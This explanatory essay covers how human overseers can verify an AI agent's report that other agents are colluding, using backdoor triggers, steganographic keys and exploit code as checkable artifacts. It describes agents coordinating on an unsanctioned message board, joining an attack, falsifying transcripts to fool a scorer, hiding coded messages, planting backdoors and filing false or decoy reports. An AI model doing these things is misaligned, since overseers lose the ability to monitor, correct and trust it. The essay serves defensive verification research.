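# Demanding checkable artifacts from an AI agent that reports collusion

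## What is demanded, and how a test turns a claim into evidence

Developers now run many AI agents side by side. These agents are language models that carry out long tasks with software tools. Agents that can reach one another may coordinate in ways that their human overseers have not permitted and cannot directly observe. A group that does this is a bloc. Humans can search for a bloc from outside, through logs and messages, or a member may break with the group and report it. That member is called a defector, whether or not it is sincere. The verifier is the humans who check the defector's story, together with their tools. The defector's account is weak evidence on its own, so the verifier can ask for artifacts, which are objects whose properties people can test without trusting the agent that supplied them.

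Such groups have already formed. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs how about 1,200 OpenAI agents met on an unsanctioned message board during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, although the company had meant to isolate them from one another. The agents sent over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September, collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* described some 18,000 posts by what outside researchers believe was a separate group. Those researchers worked from traces the agents had left on the public internet. If a group hid its messages better, researchers would have less to find, and a defector would matter more.

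Suppose a company has forty agents maintaining its software and preparing a small customer-service model for release. One of them tells the security team that five others are using steganography, hiding coded messages in ordinary-looking status updates, and that the five have planted a backdoor in the customer-service model. A backdoor is a behaviour trained into a model that appears only when a particular input, the trigger, is present. The security team can question the agent at length, and can also ask it for the key to the code and for the trigger.

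In other cases the team might ask for a coordination signal, which is a cue for members of the bloc to act together, whether they agreed on it or converged on it independently. Or it might ask for exploit code (a program for breaking into a system) that the bloc has prepared for later use.

### Why the agent's word is weak

The agent may want a reward, and a company that pays for reports will also pay for false ones unless it can tell them from true ones. Payment can also cause the offence. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* points out that a standing offer of $5,000 for each verifiable piece of evidence might lead a model to scheme and save the evidence. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI*, raise the possibility that agents take turns colluding and reporting to collect the rewards. They also expect some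 agents to file false reports against competitors.

An honest agent can be wrong. Models with similar training write alike, so a phrase that appears in five agents' updates may be a shared habit rather than a code. Idowu and colleagues note that the opposite error is also possible, because an agent may take part in a collusive pattern it learned in training and have no internal state that amounts to knowing about it. The reporting agent may also still be working for the bloc, directing the security team to innocent agents or giving it a decoy.

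How readily agents report wrongdoing depends heavily on the model. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) put agents in teams with a peer that cheated and counted how many mentioned the cheating in their final report. Claude Opus did so in 90.0% of reports without monitoring and 96.7% when it expected an auditor, and Claude Sonnet in 86.7% either way. The other models ranged from 0% to 20%. Across all models, the prospect of an audit made little difference (31.0% against 29.0%). So when a model that rarely reports cheating stays silent, a verifier learns almost nothing about whether its peers are honest. An accusation is harder to interpret, because the verifier also needs to know how often the same model accuses an innocent peer. Mentioning a teammate's cheating is also a much smaller step than revealing the secrets of a group the agent belongs to.

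If the agent supplies an object, such as a trigger or a key, the verifier has to take less on trust. Many of these objects are hard to find but easy to check. If the trigger is a sequence of five words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 3 × 10²³ candidates. There are better methods than blind search, but no team will find the right sequence by chance. Once somebody supplies the five words, the team can run the model with and without them and compare the results. Similarly, a 128-bit key has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values, but trying one takes a fraction of a second.

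An artifact that is hard to find but easy to check rules out a lucky guess, though the agent could still have produced it through its own work. A capable agent can look for software flaws itself and write exploit code the same afternoon. It can also search for a jailbreak string, text that makes a model break its rules although nobody planted it in training for that purpose, and present the string as a trigger. In both cases the artifact works, but the agent's account of it is false. An artifact therefore removes the need to trust the agent on some points but not on others, and much of the difficulty is in telling which points are which.

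### Where the idea comes from

Competition authorities offer leniency to companies that report a cartel they belong to, because members of a cartel, a secret agreement to fix prices or share out markets, know things that outsiders cannot easily discover. According to the European Commission's *Leniency* page, the Commission has run such a programme since 1996. The first company to report a cartel with enough information to start an investigation pays no fine. The next company can get a reduction of 30% to 50%, the one after that 20% to 30%, and any others up to 20%, but only if they provide evidence of "significant added value". According to Idowu and colleagues, MAN avoided a fine of around €1.2 billion by exposing a cartel of truck makers.

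Cleary Gottlieb's *Revised EU Leniency Notice* explains that an applicant for immunity has to make a detailed statement about how the cartel worked. Mondaq's *European Commission adopts new leniency framework* says that the added value of evidence depends on its nature and detail. Under the 2006 Leniency Notice, the Commission generally gives written evidence from the period of the facts more weight than evidence drawn up afterwards. This is because a note taken at a cartel meeting existed before its author had any motive to please the Commission.

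That preference applies to AI agents only with care. An agent can write convincing backdated meeting notes in seconds. System records are better, but agents can sometimes alter those too. In the July incident, Wijk and colleagues found that agents had developed ways to make their transcripts show one action while another took place, and about 7% of the roughly 1,300 transcripts contained such falsified entries. (The entries they found were small, obvious tests, and the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, not human investigators.) A record made at the time is therefore especially valuable to a verifier only if the agents could not write to where it was stored. An archived copy of a model can meet this condition. If a trigger works on a copy that the company locked away in March, the behaviour was there by March.

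A second source is proposals for making deals with AI systems whose goals differ from those of their developers. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* considers an AI that is too weak to seize control and expects to be replaced by stronger successors. Such an AI might accept payment for helping humans, which could include disclosing security vulnerabilities and collusion signals. The signals matter in untrusted monitoring, where developers use one possibly disloyal model to check the work of another, because the model being checked could mark its work so that the monitor lets it through. The developers would release part of the payment once they could partly validate the AI's cooperation, and would hold most of it in escrow until better tools allowed a proper judgement.

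An AI might accept such a deal and still have nothing persuasive to offer. A statement that it had been planning a takeover is easy to produce and could be a passing oddity of the model's output. A string that makes many copies of a model misbehave is more striking, but it might be the secret signal for a rebellion or a jailbreak that the AI devised to get paid.

Idowu and colleagues propose leniency for the agents themselves. The first agent to report a collusive pattern keeps its position and escapes sanctions, while later reports earn less. The reward should induce agents to reveal hidden information "such as steganographic keys". A human whistleblower can bring emails and documents that a regulator assesses independently, but Idowu and colleagues warn that an agent may offer summaries, probabilities or opaque internal representations that are difficult to validate. They also warn that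 the work of sorting through false reports could overwhelm the system. These concerns seem right about testimony, but they apply less to a key, because the verifier can try it on messages the company already holds.

The nearest thing to a trial is a simulation by Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) in *Breaking the Secret*. Ten agents drew tasks from a common pool, and two to five of them colluded. Every agent paid a deposit on joining, and a colluder that reported the group collected the other members' deposits. To discourage false accusations, the reporter had to stake a deposit of its own. With one sincere reporter and two false ones, the system confirmed one of the three reports. However, the reporter submits only a description of the event, the agents involved and the time, which the manager checks by watching whether the accused then behave as described. If the accused learn of the report,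 they can stop colluding and make the reporter look like a liar. Liu and colleagues answer that members who withdraw would forfeit any collateral they had paid into the collusion, but this holds only if the group collects collateral. A backdoor is less subject to this problem because it stays in the model until somebody trains it out.

No published experiment appears to have tried the whole procedure, in which a model belongs to a bloc, breaks with it, and hands over a key, a trigger or a piece of code for humans to test. Experiments that offered models deals have asked for less. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic offered Claude 3 Opus the chance to object openly to tasks it disliked, in one version with up to $4,000 for causes of its choice. Transformer reports that the model took the deal over 75% of the time, but that the money had no more effect than the chance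 to take its objection to Fish directly. Wijk and colleagues report that one agent in the Hugging Face attack judged the activity malicious and stayed out, which is much less than delivering evidence. The case for demanding artifacts therefore rests on studies of the procedure's parts, such as whether models know their own triggers and how well tests separate real codes from imagined ones.

### Four questions about an artifact

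Suppose the defector hands over five words and says they are the trigger. The security team's first question is whether the artifact works, and a function test answers it by checking that the artifact does what the defector says it does. Here the customer-service model should behave normally without the words and, with them, do the specific thing the defector described, such as revealing account details. This is usually the easiest question to answer, because the team controls the model and can repeat the test as often as it likes.

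An origin test then checks whether the bloc planted or agreed on the artifact, or whether the defector found it or invented it for the occasion. The five words might be a jailbreak string, a real backdoor that the defector planted alone last week, or a backdoor that came with a third party's training data and has nothing to do with any agent in the company. All of these would pass the function test.

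The team also has to ask which agents are involved. The defector has accused five by name. A working trigger is evidence about the customer-service model but not, by itself, about those five. A working key is somewhat more useful because it can show which agents' messages contain hidden text, though an agent might have relayed a message without being able to read it. If the company plans to retrain or shut down particular agents, this question is the most important one, and it is also where the verifier is most tempted to rely on the defector's word.

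The last thing to check is completeness, the share of the bloc's real artifacts that the defector has disclosed. If the bloc has three backdoors, a defector may reveal only one because it wants to sell the others later, because the bloc told it about only one, or because it is still loyal to the bloc. Testing the disclosed backdoor's trigger cannot show how many others exist. Redwood Research's idea of withholding payment until later tools can examine the AI's conduct is partly a response to this problem.

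The team can be more certain of some answers than of others. In the running case, it might be nearly certain that the trigger works, fairly confident that somebody planted it on purpose, and unsure about two of the five accused agents, with no idea what else is in the model. The urgent decision may need only some of these answers. Delaying the release of the customer-service model requires little more than knowing whether the trigger works.

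### The arithmetic of a passed test

How far should a passed test move the verifier? Bayes' rule gives the answer in terms of odds, the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false:

posterior odds = prior odds × (chance of passing if the claim is true ÷ chance of passing if the claim is false)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Suppose the security team gives the defector's claim a 10% chance of being true before the test, so the prior odds are 1 to 9. Suppose also that a true claim passes the test 90% of the time and a false one 1% of the time. The likelihood ratio for a pass is then 90, so if the claim passes, the posterior odds are 90 to 9, or 10 to 1, which is a probability of about 91%.

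If a false claim passes 30% of the time, the likelihood ratio drops to 3. The posterior odds are then 3 to 9, a probability of 25%. The defector, the artifact and the result are the same as before, but the team now thinks the claim is probably false, when before it was nearly convinced. The table gives the probability after a pass for other starting points, with true claims still passing 90% of the time.

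| Chance that a false claim passes | Starting from 1% | Starting from 10% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 48% | 91% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 50% | 90% |
| 30% | 3% | 25% | 75% |

The prior is a judgement, and the 10% is only an illustration. The July incident shows that blocs can grow to hundreds of agents within days. But it happened among tens of thousands of agents running at once, many of them on impossible tasks, with a shared server where they could leave messages, so it can't be used to estimate the rate for a company with forty agents on routine work. People on the security team will start from different priors. Those differences matter less when the test has a low false pass rate, so it is better to put effort into the test than into arguing about the prior.

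The pass rate for false claims is also easy to underestimate, because it covers every way the claim could be false, including deliberate fraud. If nine in ten false claims are honest mistakes, which pass 1% of the time, and one in ten comes from an agent that searched for a jailbreak string, which passes 90% of the time, the overall rate is about 10% (0.9 × 1% plus 0.1 × 90%). A pass then raises the probability that the claim is true from 10% to only 50%. A team that measured the rate only on random strings would use 1% and wrongly put that probability at 91%.

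The false pass rate also determines whether lying is profitable. Under the rule used by Liu and colleagues, a reporter who accuses five others wins five deposits if the manager believes the accusation and loses one if not. A liar therefore breaks even if the manager believes one in six false accusations. With a false pass rate of 1%, the liar loses 0.94 of a deposit on average; at 30%, it gains 0.8. So a poor test both misleads the verifier and encourages more false reports, which lowers the prior probability that the next defector's report is true.

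The same rule applies to a failed test. With pass rates of 90% for true claims and 1% for false ones, a failure lowers the claim's probability from 10% to about 1%. The 90% figure assumes that a truthful defector can nearly always produce a working artifact, which is doubtful because a model may not know its own trigger. If truthful defectors succeed only 30% of the time, a failure lowers the probability only from 10% to about 7%.

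If the defector supplies both a key and a trigger, the team can multiply the two likelihood ratios, provided the results are independent both when the claim is true and when it is false. Two tests with a ratio of 3 each would then give a combined ratio of 9 and bring the claim's probability to 50%. Often the results will not be independent, because an agent skilled enough to fake one artifact can probably fake another, and a bloc that feeds its defector decoys can supply one for each test.

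### Controls

For the arithmetic, the verifier uses controls to estimate how often false claims pass. A control is a comparison case that shows what the test returns when the claim is false. For the trigger, the team can try sham triggers, which are other five-word sequences that are equally odd. If the customer-service model leaks account details for many of these as well, it has a general weakness and the defector's words have no special effect. The team can also try the real words on a clean model that the accused agents never touched. If that model misbehaves too, the words look like a jailbreak string. For the hidden code, the control is to decode with a wrong key, because people often find meaning in noise and a loose enough decoding procedure will produce something readable from any key.

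A control has to match the real case in everything except the point at issue. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) uses this kind of design to test monitors that try to detect collusion from agents' messages and internal activations. Groups of agents discuss a decision in public for four rounds and then vote between two options. Some agents receive a private instruction to steer the group towards one option without being noticed. Until that instruction arrives, a colluder's input is identical to an honest agent's. The study reports how many colluding groups a monitor catches when it raises a false alarm in 1% of honest episodes.

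It reports results at a false alarm rate of one in a thousand only where there are enough honest episodes to measure that rate, and tests of artifacts call for the same restraint. Twenty sham triggers that all fail are too few to show a false pass rate of 1%. If none of *n* shams passes, the 95% upper confidence limit on the false pass rate is about 3 divided by *n*. For twenty shams the exact limit is roughly 14%, so a claim that was 10% likely before the test could be as little as 42% likely after a pass. The team needs about 300 shams with no passes to support a rate of 1%, and about 3,000 for 0.1%. Running that many takes little compute when each trial is a short run of a small model, but much more when each trial is a day of work by a group of agents in a realistic setting.

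Whoever scores the results should not know which runs used the real artifact. Many of the judgments are matters of degree, such as how evasive a reply is or how much sense a decoded sentence makes, and a scorer who expects the real trigger to work will tend to see it working.

Testing more shams doesn't help rule out that the agent searched for a jailbreak string, since shams are random strings and such an agent wouldn't submit one. The team needs a control that imitates the fraud. It can give comparable agents, with no knowledge of any backdoor, the same access and time, and ask each to produce a string that passes. If three out of ten succeed, the 30% row of the table applies.

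### Fixing the claim before the test

All of this assumes that the claim doesn't change during testing. Suppose the defector's key yields gibberish, and the defector explains that the code applies only to updates sent on weekdays. When that fails too, the defector says it remembers that the agents skip every third word. Each explanation may be sincere, but each creates a new test with another chance of passing by luck. If one attempt at a false claim passes 1% of the time, then 36 independent attempts give a 30% chance that at least one passes (1 − 0.99³⁶). The defector can therefore turn the strong test of the earlier example into the weak one by repeatedly revising its explanation, and a team that records only the successful attempt will still be 91% confident in the claim.

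The defector should therefore commit to a statement of its claim before anyone runs a test. In the running case, the statement would give the exact words of the trigger, the version of the model in which they work, the behaviour they produce and roughly how often. The team adds the number of runs and the result that will count as a pass, then stores the statement where no agent can alter it. A defector that withholds its evidence until it is assured of leniency can first submit a cryptographic hash of the statement, a short fingerprint that will not match if anyone later changes a word. The team should also decide in advance how much honest imprecision to allow. For example, a defector that recalls only four of the trigger's five words may say so, and the team can count each candidate for the missing word as a separate attempt.

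Fixing the claim also means keeping the defector away from the test material. An agent that has seen the status updates can construct a key that decodes them into whatever it likes. The team should test the key on messages that the defector has not seen and could not have influenced, and should choose those messages after receiving the key. Liu and colleagues build a version of this into their scheme by requiring the report before the collusion happens, so that the defector has to predict what the accused will do.

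The team need not discard a revised claim, because models make errors of recall, as people do. It can record the failure, write down the new version, and test that version on fresh material as a separate claim, with a prior that reflects the earlier failure.

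## Whether a defecting model can produce an artifact, and what its failure shows

A failed test is strong evidence against a claim only if truthful defectors usually pass. But a truthful defector may have no artifact to hand over, or may hand over one that doesn't work. How often this happens depends first on where the artifact is.

### Where the artifact is

An agent's context is the text it can currently read, including its instructions, messages from other agents and tool output. If the accused agents recently sent the defector their key, the defector can copy it from its context. Hours later the key may be gone, because the software that runs long tasks often shortens or clears the context to make room.

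Files and logs last longer, and the defector only has to know where they are, because the security team can fetch them. The defector might direct the team to a shared note that contains the key, or to the folder where the five agents kept the data they used to plant the backdoor.

The hardest case is an artifact that exists only in the defector's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how a model responds to input. Suppose the company fine-tuned (trained further) all six agents on data that somebody had tampered with, and they now approve one another's work whenever it contains a certain phrase. The defector acts on the phrase and might even notice that some of its approvals are odd, but no message or file mentions the phrase, so the defector has no text to copy it from.

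In the running case, the backdoor is in a different model, so the defector can't find the trigger by examining itself. It must have learned the trigger from somewhere, and the team can ask where. Most research on whether models know their own triggers concerns the harder case, where the model being questioned has the backdoor.

### Acting on a trigger without being able to name it

A language model learns to predict text from the text that comes before it. In the training examples that plant a backdoor, the trigger is in the user's request and the bad behaviour is in the reply, so training makes the reply more likely given the request. It does little to make the request more likely given the reply, which is the connection the model needs to answer a question about what triggers the behaviour.

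Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, showed how complete this one-way learning can be. The reversal curse is that a model trained on "A is B" does not thereby learn "B is A". They fine-tuned GPT-3 on statements about invented people, such as the composer of an invented piece of music, with 30 paraphrases of each statement. When the statements gave the description before the name, the largest model supplied the correct name for 96.7% of the descriptions. When the statements gave the name first, it supplied none. It assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random one, so there was no partial knowledge for better questions to elicit.

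In another experiment, closer to a backdoor, Berglund and colleagues trained Llama models on instructions that each paired a question with the answer to give. The models later answered over 80% of the questions correctly when the instructions had mentioned the question first, but under 7% when they had mentioned the answer first.

The curse does not apply to text in the context, where a model that reads "A is B" can easily work out "B is A". So a defector that still has the bloc's message announcing its trigger in context should be able to answer questions about the trigger in either direction, while one that learned the trigger in training may be able to answer in only one.

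Those results came from 2023 models, and the effect depends on how developers train a model. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) found that GLM, which is trained on a different objective from Llama, reached about 80% accuracy on a reversed task where Llama scored 0%. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping units such as names intact, and got far better results on reversal tasks. Neither remedy helps much with a hidden trigger unless someone applies it to the data used to plant the trigger, and whoever plants a backdoor has no reason to do that.

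### Training a model to find its own trigger

Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, tried to overcome the problem with further training. They took five backdoors from earlier publications and planted them in small open models. Four went into Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the fifth, which concerns programming, went into Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct. The table shows how often the poisoned models misbehaved on test requests.

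| What the trigger makes the model do | Form of the trigger | Misbehaviour without trigger | Misbehaviour with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply with harmful requests | One word | 14.5% | 79.4% |
| Comply with harmful requests (planted using only harmless examples) | Two-word phrase | 14.3% | 67.3% |
| Ignore an instruction to stay on one subject | Four letter pairs in a fixed order | 6.8% | 85.4% |
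| Produce gibberish | One character, ten times | 2.5% | 100% |
| Write insecure code | Phrase stating the year | 17.3% | 53.6% |

To find out whether a model knew its trigger, Shen and colleagues gave it an explanation of backdoors, a description of the bad behaviour and a request without the trigger, and asked it to reason about itself and propose one trigger. They sampled *k* guesses for each request and kept the one closest to the truth. The awareness score is then

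awareness = average over requests of |s′ ∩ s| ÷ |s′ ∪ s|

where *s* is the true trigger and *s′* the best guess. The top of the fraction counts what the guess and the trigger have in common, and the bottom counts everything that appears in either. Counting in words, a model that named four words of a five-word trigger and nothing else would score 0.8. If it added three wrong words, it would score 0.5.

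After ordinary poisoning, the two models in the first experiment scored 0. Shen and colleagues then tried reversal training, in which the model read the reply from each training example and had to produce the request, including the trigger. With 200 guesses per request, the scores rose only to 0.02 and 0.042. Earlier researchers had reported success with reversal training on larger models, such as Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o, and on simpler backdoors, so model size may matter a good deal.

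The researchers next used reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that receive a high reward more likely. For each of 100 requests, the model proposed eight candidate triggers. The researchers attached each candidate to ten other requests and had a frozen copy of the poisoned model answer them. Another model then judged what share of the answers, *E*, showed the bad behaviour. The reward was (E + E × L) ÷ 2, where *L* is a score for brevity. *L* is 1 for a candidate of a single token (a word or piece of a word), falls to about a half at 20 tokens, and drops quickly towards zero after that. A candidate that never triggers the bad behaviour gets no reward, however short it is.

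Awareness with five guesses was at most 0.008 before this stage and between about 0.54 and 1.00 after it. The gibberish model scored lowest. It proposed five of the repeated characters where the planted trigger had ten, but five were enough to set the model off, so the answer was entirely correct when judged by function. As a further check, the researchers retrained the poisoned models to behave well when the recovered triggers were present. Misbehaviour in response to the true triggers then fell to about 5% or less in all five models.

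In four of the five cases the reward jumped suddenly. For the one-word trigger it went from near zero to about 0.8 within some 20 training steps. Shen and colleagues compare this to a moment of insight, but it may simply be the point at which a rare correct guess is repeated often enough to take over, since their method stores promising candidates and keeps feeding them back into training. When they removed the store in a run with a different trigger, the model proposed the correct trigger 13 times but failed to settle on it, and the reward levelled off at around 0.3. Under either explanation, the model must first produce the correct guess, and it is unlikely to produce four letter pairs in a fixed order by chance.

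Only the code model's reward rose gradually. It kept finding ordinary phrases that made it write insecure code even though nobody had planted them, and these earned a steady reward. The model wrote insecure code 17% of the time without a trigger, so such phrases could strengthen an existing tendency. Distinguishing them from a planted trigger requires an origin test, which the reward did not include.

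The main difficulty for a verifier is that the method uses the function test as the reward, so a model trained this way will offer whatever passes the test. A pass is therefore weak evidence that the bloc planted the phrase. The procedure is closer to searching a model for triggers than to questioning a witness. A team that wants to do both should keep an untouched copy of the defector from when it came forward.

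The method also requires the fine-tuning data, not only the finished model. Reinforcement learning failed when Shen and colleagues skipped the reversal training. That training reused the poisoned data, so the model had practised writing requests that contained the trigger before it began guessing. A company with the fine-tuning data can run the reversal training without knowing which examples are poisoned. The questioner must also know what the backdoor does, though a defector could explain this.

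The experiment did not test whether models would be willing to reveal their triggers. The models had no stake in keeping them secret, whereas a member of a bloc might. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only guesses that the model makes at least occasionally, so it could not train a model that consistently avoided the right answer. The results are some evidence of what a cooperative defector could do with help, but they are very little evidence about one that is holding back.

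### Describing the behaviour without the trigger

Other researchers have asked models to describe the hidden behaviour, which is easier. Their usual tool is an adapter, a small set of extra weights that they train to make a modified model describe itself. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, made thousands of model variants that each brought up a secret topic only if the user's message began with a particular code. On 100 variants that weren't used to train the adapter, answers about the topic scored 4.76 out of 5 with the adapter, against 1.21 when the model was asked without it. The researchers asked only for the topic, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models could have given the code.

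Later work suggests that they would have struggled. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained an adapter on models with hundreds of known behaviours, then tested it on unfamiliar ones. One test used nine models that complied with harmful requests if the user wrote them in a cipher. With the adapter, seven of the nine correctly reported the missing refusals at least once in five attempts, but none mentioned the cipher. Shenoy and colleagues find this unsurprising, because the cipher's name had appeared only in users' messages during training, and the models had never learned to produce it. Other triggers also usually appear only in users' messages, so models don't learn to produce them either.

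Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, found the same limit with a different method. They trained a separate adapter for each suspect model on that model's fine-tuning data, and obtained some correct reports of each of the seven behaviours they had implanted. However, the reports often included an invented condition for the behaviour. For example, a model that switched to French after seeing a rare token might correctly report the French but give a user's Spanish greeting as the trigger.

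If the defector's knowledge is in its weights, it can be right about what a backdoor does and wrong about what activates it, without intending to deceive. The security team should record these as separate claims. If the defector says that a Spanish greeting makes it approve bad code, and the greeting does nothing, the team has learned that the reported trigger is wrong, but much less about whether a backdoor exists.

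A description alone is weak evidence, though, because adapters also confidently report behaviours that aren't there. Across the seven implanted behaviours and one harmless control, Kutsyk and Zieliński classed 29% of all responses from their own adapters as hallucinated behaviour, and 59% of those from Shenoy and colleagues' adapter.

There is some evidence that training can overcome a model's concealment. On a benchmark of 56 models trained not to confess, an investigating agent equipped with Shenoy and colleagues' adapter identified the hidden behaviour 59% of the time, against 53% with the next best tool. *Split Personality Training* (2026) gives a model a second, "honest" persona, which detected misbehaviour with 96% accuracy on one auditing benchmark and could often list the ways the model had learned to exploit its reward. A model that understands what the adapter is for and works against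 it would be a harder test than these models, which had learned a habit of denial.

Larger models do better with this kind of help. In the Qwen3 family, Shenoy and colleagues found that the rate of correct reports with the adapter rose from 37.7% at 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3% at 14 billion. Without the adapter, it stayed below 10% at every size. These figures are for descriptions of behaviours similar to those in the adapter's training, and the models are far smaller than those companies now use as agents.

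Investigators may also be able to find a trigger without relying on the model's self-report. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, compared a suspect model's weights with those of the model it was made from and with several harmless fine-tunes, then ranked every token in the vocabulary by how unusually the changes acted on it. For all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger. The models had fewer than 400 million parameters and the task was artificial, so the method may not carry over to a working agent. Still, the result shows that a trigger can be read from the weights. A model's failure to name its trigger is therefore poor evidence that it has none, and the defector may help most by saying which model to examine.

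### Whether the bloc leaves anything behind

In the cases so far, the artifact existed somewhere. But a careful bloc might destroy its notes or never make any, and then even a fully informed defector would have no artifact to show.

Cartels face the same choice, and they keep a surprising amount of evidence. *The Impact of Leniency and Whistleblowing Programs on Cartels* (Aubert, Rey and Kovacic, 2005) describes the Austrian banks that the European Commission convicted in 2002. Investigators found hundreds of documents, some of which mentioned the need to avoid or destroy traces of the banks' meetings.

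One reason they give is that an agreement covering many products and contingencies is too complicated to remember. This reason applies fairly strongly to AI agents, which may lose their context between tasks and have to leave notes for themselves or their successors. The agents in the July 2026 incident left many messages and files.

A colluding firm also has reason to keep evidence if it suspects that its partner is keeping some. Aubert and colleagues model two firms that collude until one of them makes an innovation that ends the cartel, at which point both may report it. If an audit and such an innovation each have a 10% chance of occurring in each period, the firms would jointly prefer to destroy all evidence unless the reward for reporting exceeded 2.8 times the fine. But a firm that expects its partner to keep evidence does better to keep its own, even if the first to report still has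 to pay nearly a tenth of the fine.

Evidence can also hold a cartel together. If each member can prove the others' guilt, each can threaten to report anyone who breaks the agreement. Members may exchange price and sales records to show that a partner's bad month was due to bad luck, not cheating. Inside a firm, an employee who arranged the deal may keep proof that the orders came from superiors, or use it to bargain for a raise.

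These motives apply more strongly to a bloc whose members have differing interests. Agents built on different models, or working for different companies, might want proof of one another's compliance. Copies of a single model with the same goal have less reason to be suspicious of one another, and less reason to keep records beyond what they need to remember. If so, a defector would have the least evidence to produce when the bloc's members trust one another most.

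Some coordination needs no communication. In what economists call tacit collusion, firms keep prices high because each expects the others to do the same, without having discussed it. The European Commission treated the parallel movement of wood pulp prices between 1971 and 1981 as evidence of collusion, but the European Court of Justice overruled it. Aubert and colleagues exclude tacit collusion from their analysis by assuming that firms must communicate and that communication leaves traces. A demand for artifacts rests on the same assumptions. If five copies of a model each approve the others' bad code because each reasons that the others will do the same, there is no key, message or agreed phrase to produce, and a truthful copy could report only its own inclination.

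### What silence shows

When should the verifier count a defector's failure to produce an artifact against it? Economists have studied a similar question about sellers who know the quality of their goods and can prove it. Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, both published in 1981, show that if buyers know the seller has the evidence, they will assume the worst when the seller withholds it, so sellers disclose nearly everything.

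Suppose an accused agent holds a log of its own actions that would earn it a score from 1 (damning) to 5 (exonerating), with each score equally likely. The security team knows the log exists. If all agents withheld their logs, the team would assume the average score, 3, so an agent with a 4 or a 5 would do better to show its log. Once those agents have done so, the average among the rest is 2, and an agent with a 3 will show its log too. That lowers the average to 1.5, which gives an agent with a 2 reason to do the same. Only agents with a 1 stay silent, so the team can treat silence as a 1.

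The argument holds only if disclosure itself has no downside, nobody can forge the evidence, and the team knows that the agent has it. Ronald Dye dropped the last assumption in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), which concerns company managers who may or may not have received news. Investors can't tell whether a silent manager has heard nothing or is withholding bad news, so managers with bad news can pass as uninformed by staying silent.

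In the example, suppose that only half of the agents have a log, and that the team can't tell which. Agents with a 3, 4 or 5 still disclose. Those with a 1 or a 2 now stay silent, because the silent group also includes the agents with no log, who average 3. They raise the silent group's average to about 2.6, which is better than a 1 or a 2. The process stops there, and the team can no longer infer the worst from silence.

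A defector's position is like that of Dye's managers, except that the honest party may be the one with nothing to show. This helps a false reporter, which can say that its knowledge came from training or that the bloc kept no records, because some truthful defectors will say the same.

The size of the effect is easy to work out. Let the prior probability that a report is true be 50%, and let false reporters produce an artifact that passes 5% of the time. Assume that truthful defectors who hold a working artifact always hand it over. If 95% of truthful defectors hold one, the probability that a report is true when no working artifact appears is

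(0.5 × 0.05) ÷ (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 5%.

If only 40% hold one, it is

(0.5 × 0.60) ÷ (0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 39%.

In the first case, the team can reasonably drop the matter unless the stakes are very high. In the second, the lack of an artifact has lowered the team's estimate only from 50% to 39%.

The share of truthful defectors who hold an artifact therefore matters a great deal, but nobody has measured it for AI agents. The team can estimate it from where the artifact is supposed to be. If the defector says it read the key in a message an hour ago, and the company's records show that the message is still in its context, the share should be close to 100%, and failure is strong evidence that the report is false. If the claim is about a trigger in the defector's own weights, the near-zero scores that Shen and colleagues found before reinforcement learning suggest a very low share,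 at least in small models. The team should make this estimate before it asks for the artifact and rely on system records where it can, because a false reporter will choose the story that makes failure look most innocent.

### What a strict demand costs

Suppose the security team acts only on reports that come with a working artifact. The table covers 100 reports, of which 50 are true, and uses the same 5% pass rate for false reporters.

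| Truthful defectors who hold a working artifact | Chance the report is true if one appears | Chance the report is true if none appears | True reports rejected, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 5% | 2.5 |
| 70% | 93% | 24% | 15 |
| 40% | 89% | 39% | 30 |
| 10% | 67% | 49% | 45 |

A working artifact remains fairly convincing even when few truthful defectors have one, but the lack of one is no longer good evidence that a report is false. If 40% of truthful defectors have an artifact, the strict rule rejects all but 2.5 of the 50 false reports, but it also rejects 30 of the 50 true ones.

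Whether that is acceptable depends on what the team would do with a report. At a probability of 39%, acting is worthwhile if ignoring a true report would do more than about 1.6 times as much harm as acting on a false one. Delaying the customer-service model by a week easily meets that condition if the alternative is a release that leaks account details, but shutting down five agents that may be innocent might not. At a probability of 5%, ignoring a true report would have to do more than 19 times as much harm. It makes sense to require an artifact for drastic measures against particular agents, but to let an unsupported report justify minor precautions such as a delay, a log search or closer monitoring.

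Penalties for failure need similar care. Aubert and colleagues show that an authority which sometimes makes mistakes can combine a reward for confirmed reports with a fine for unconfirmed ones so that only true reports are profitable. Leaving aside their allowance for audits, a defector that expects to pass 40% of the time gains on average if the reward is more than 1.5 times the penalty. A false reporter that passes 5% of the time loses on average if the reward is less than 19 times the penalty, so a wide range of rewards meets both conditions. But this works only for a defector that is unsure whether its artifact will pass. One that knows it has nothing to show can expect only the penalty, so it will either keep quiet or try to manufacture an artifact.

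A defector might search for a jailbreak string to support a true story. When the team discovers the fraud, it will probably dismiss the whole report. A team that accepts "I have no artifact" without penalty gives the defector less reason to fake one.

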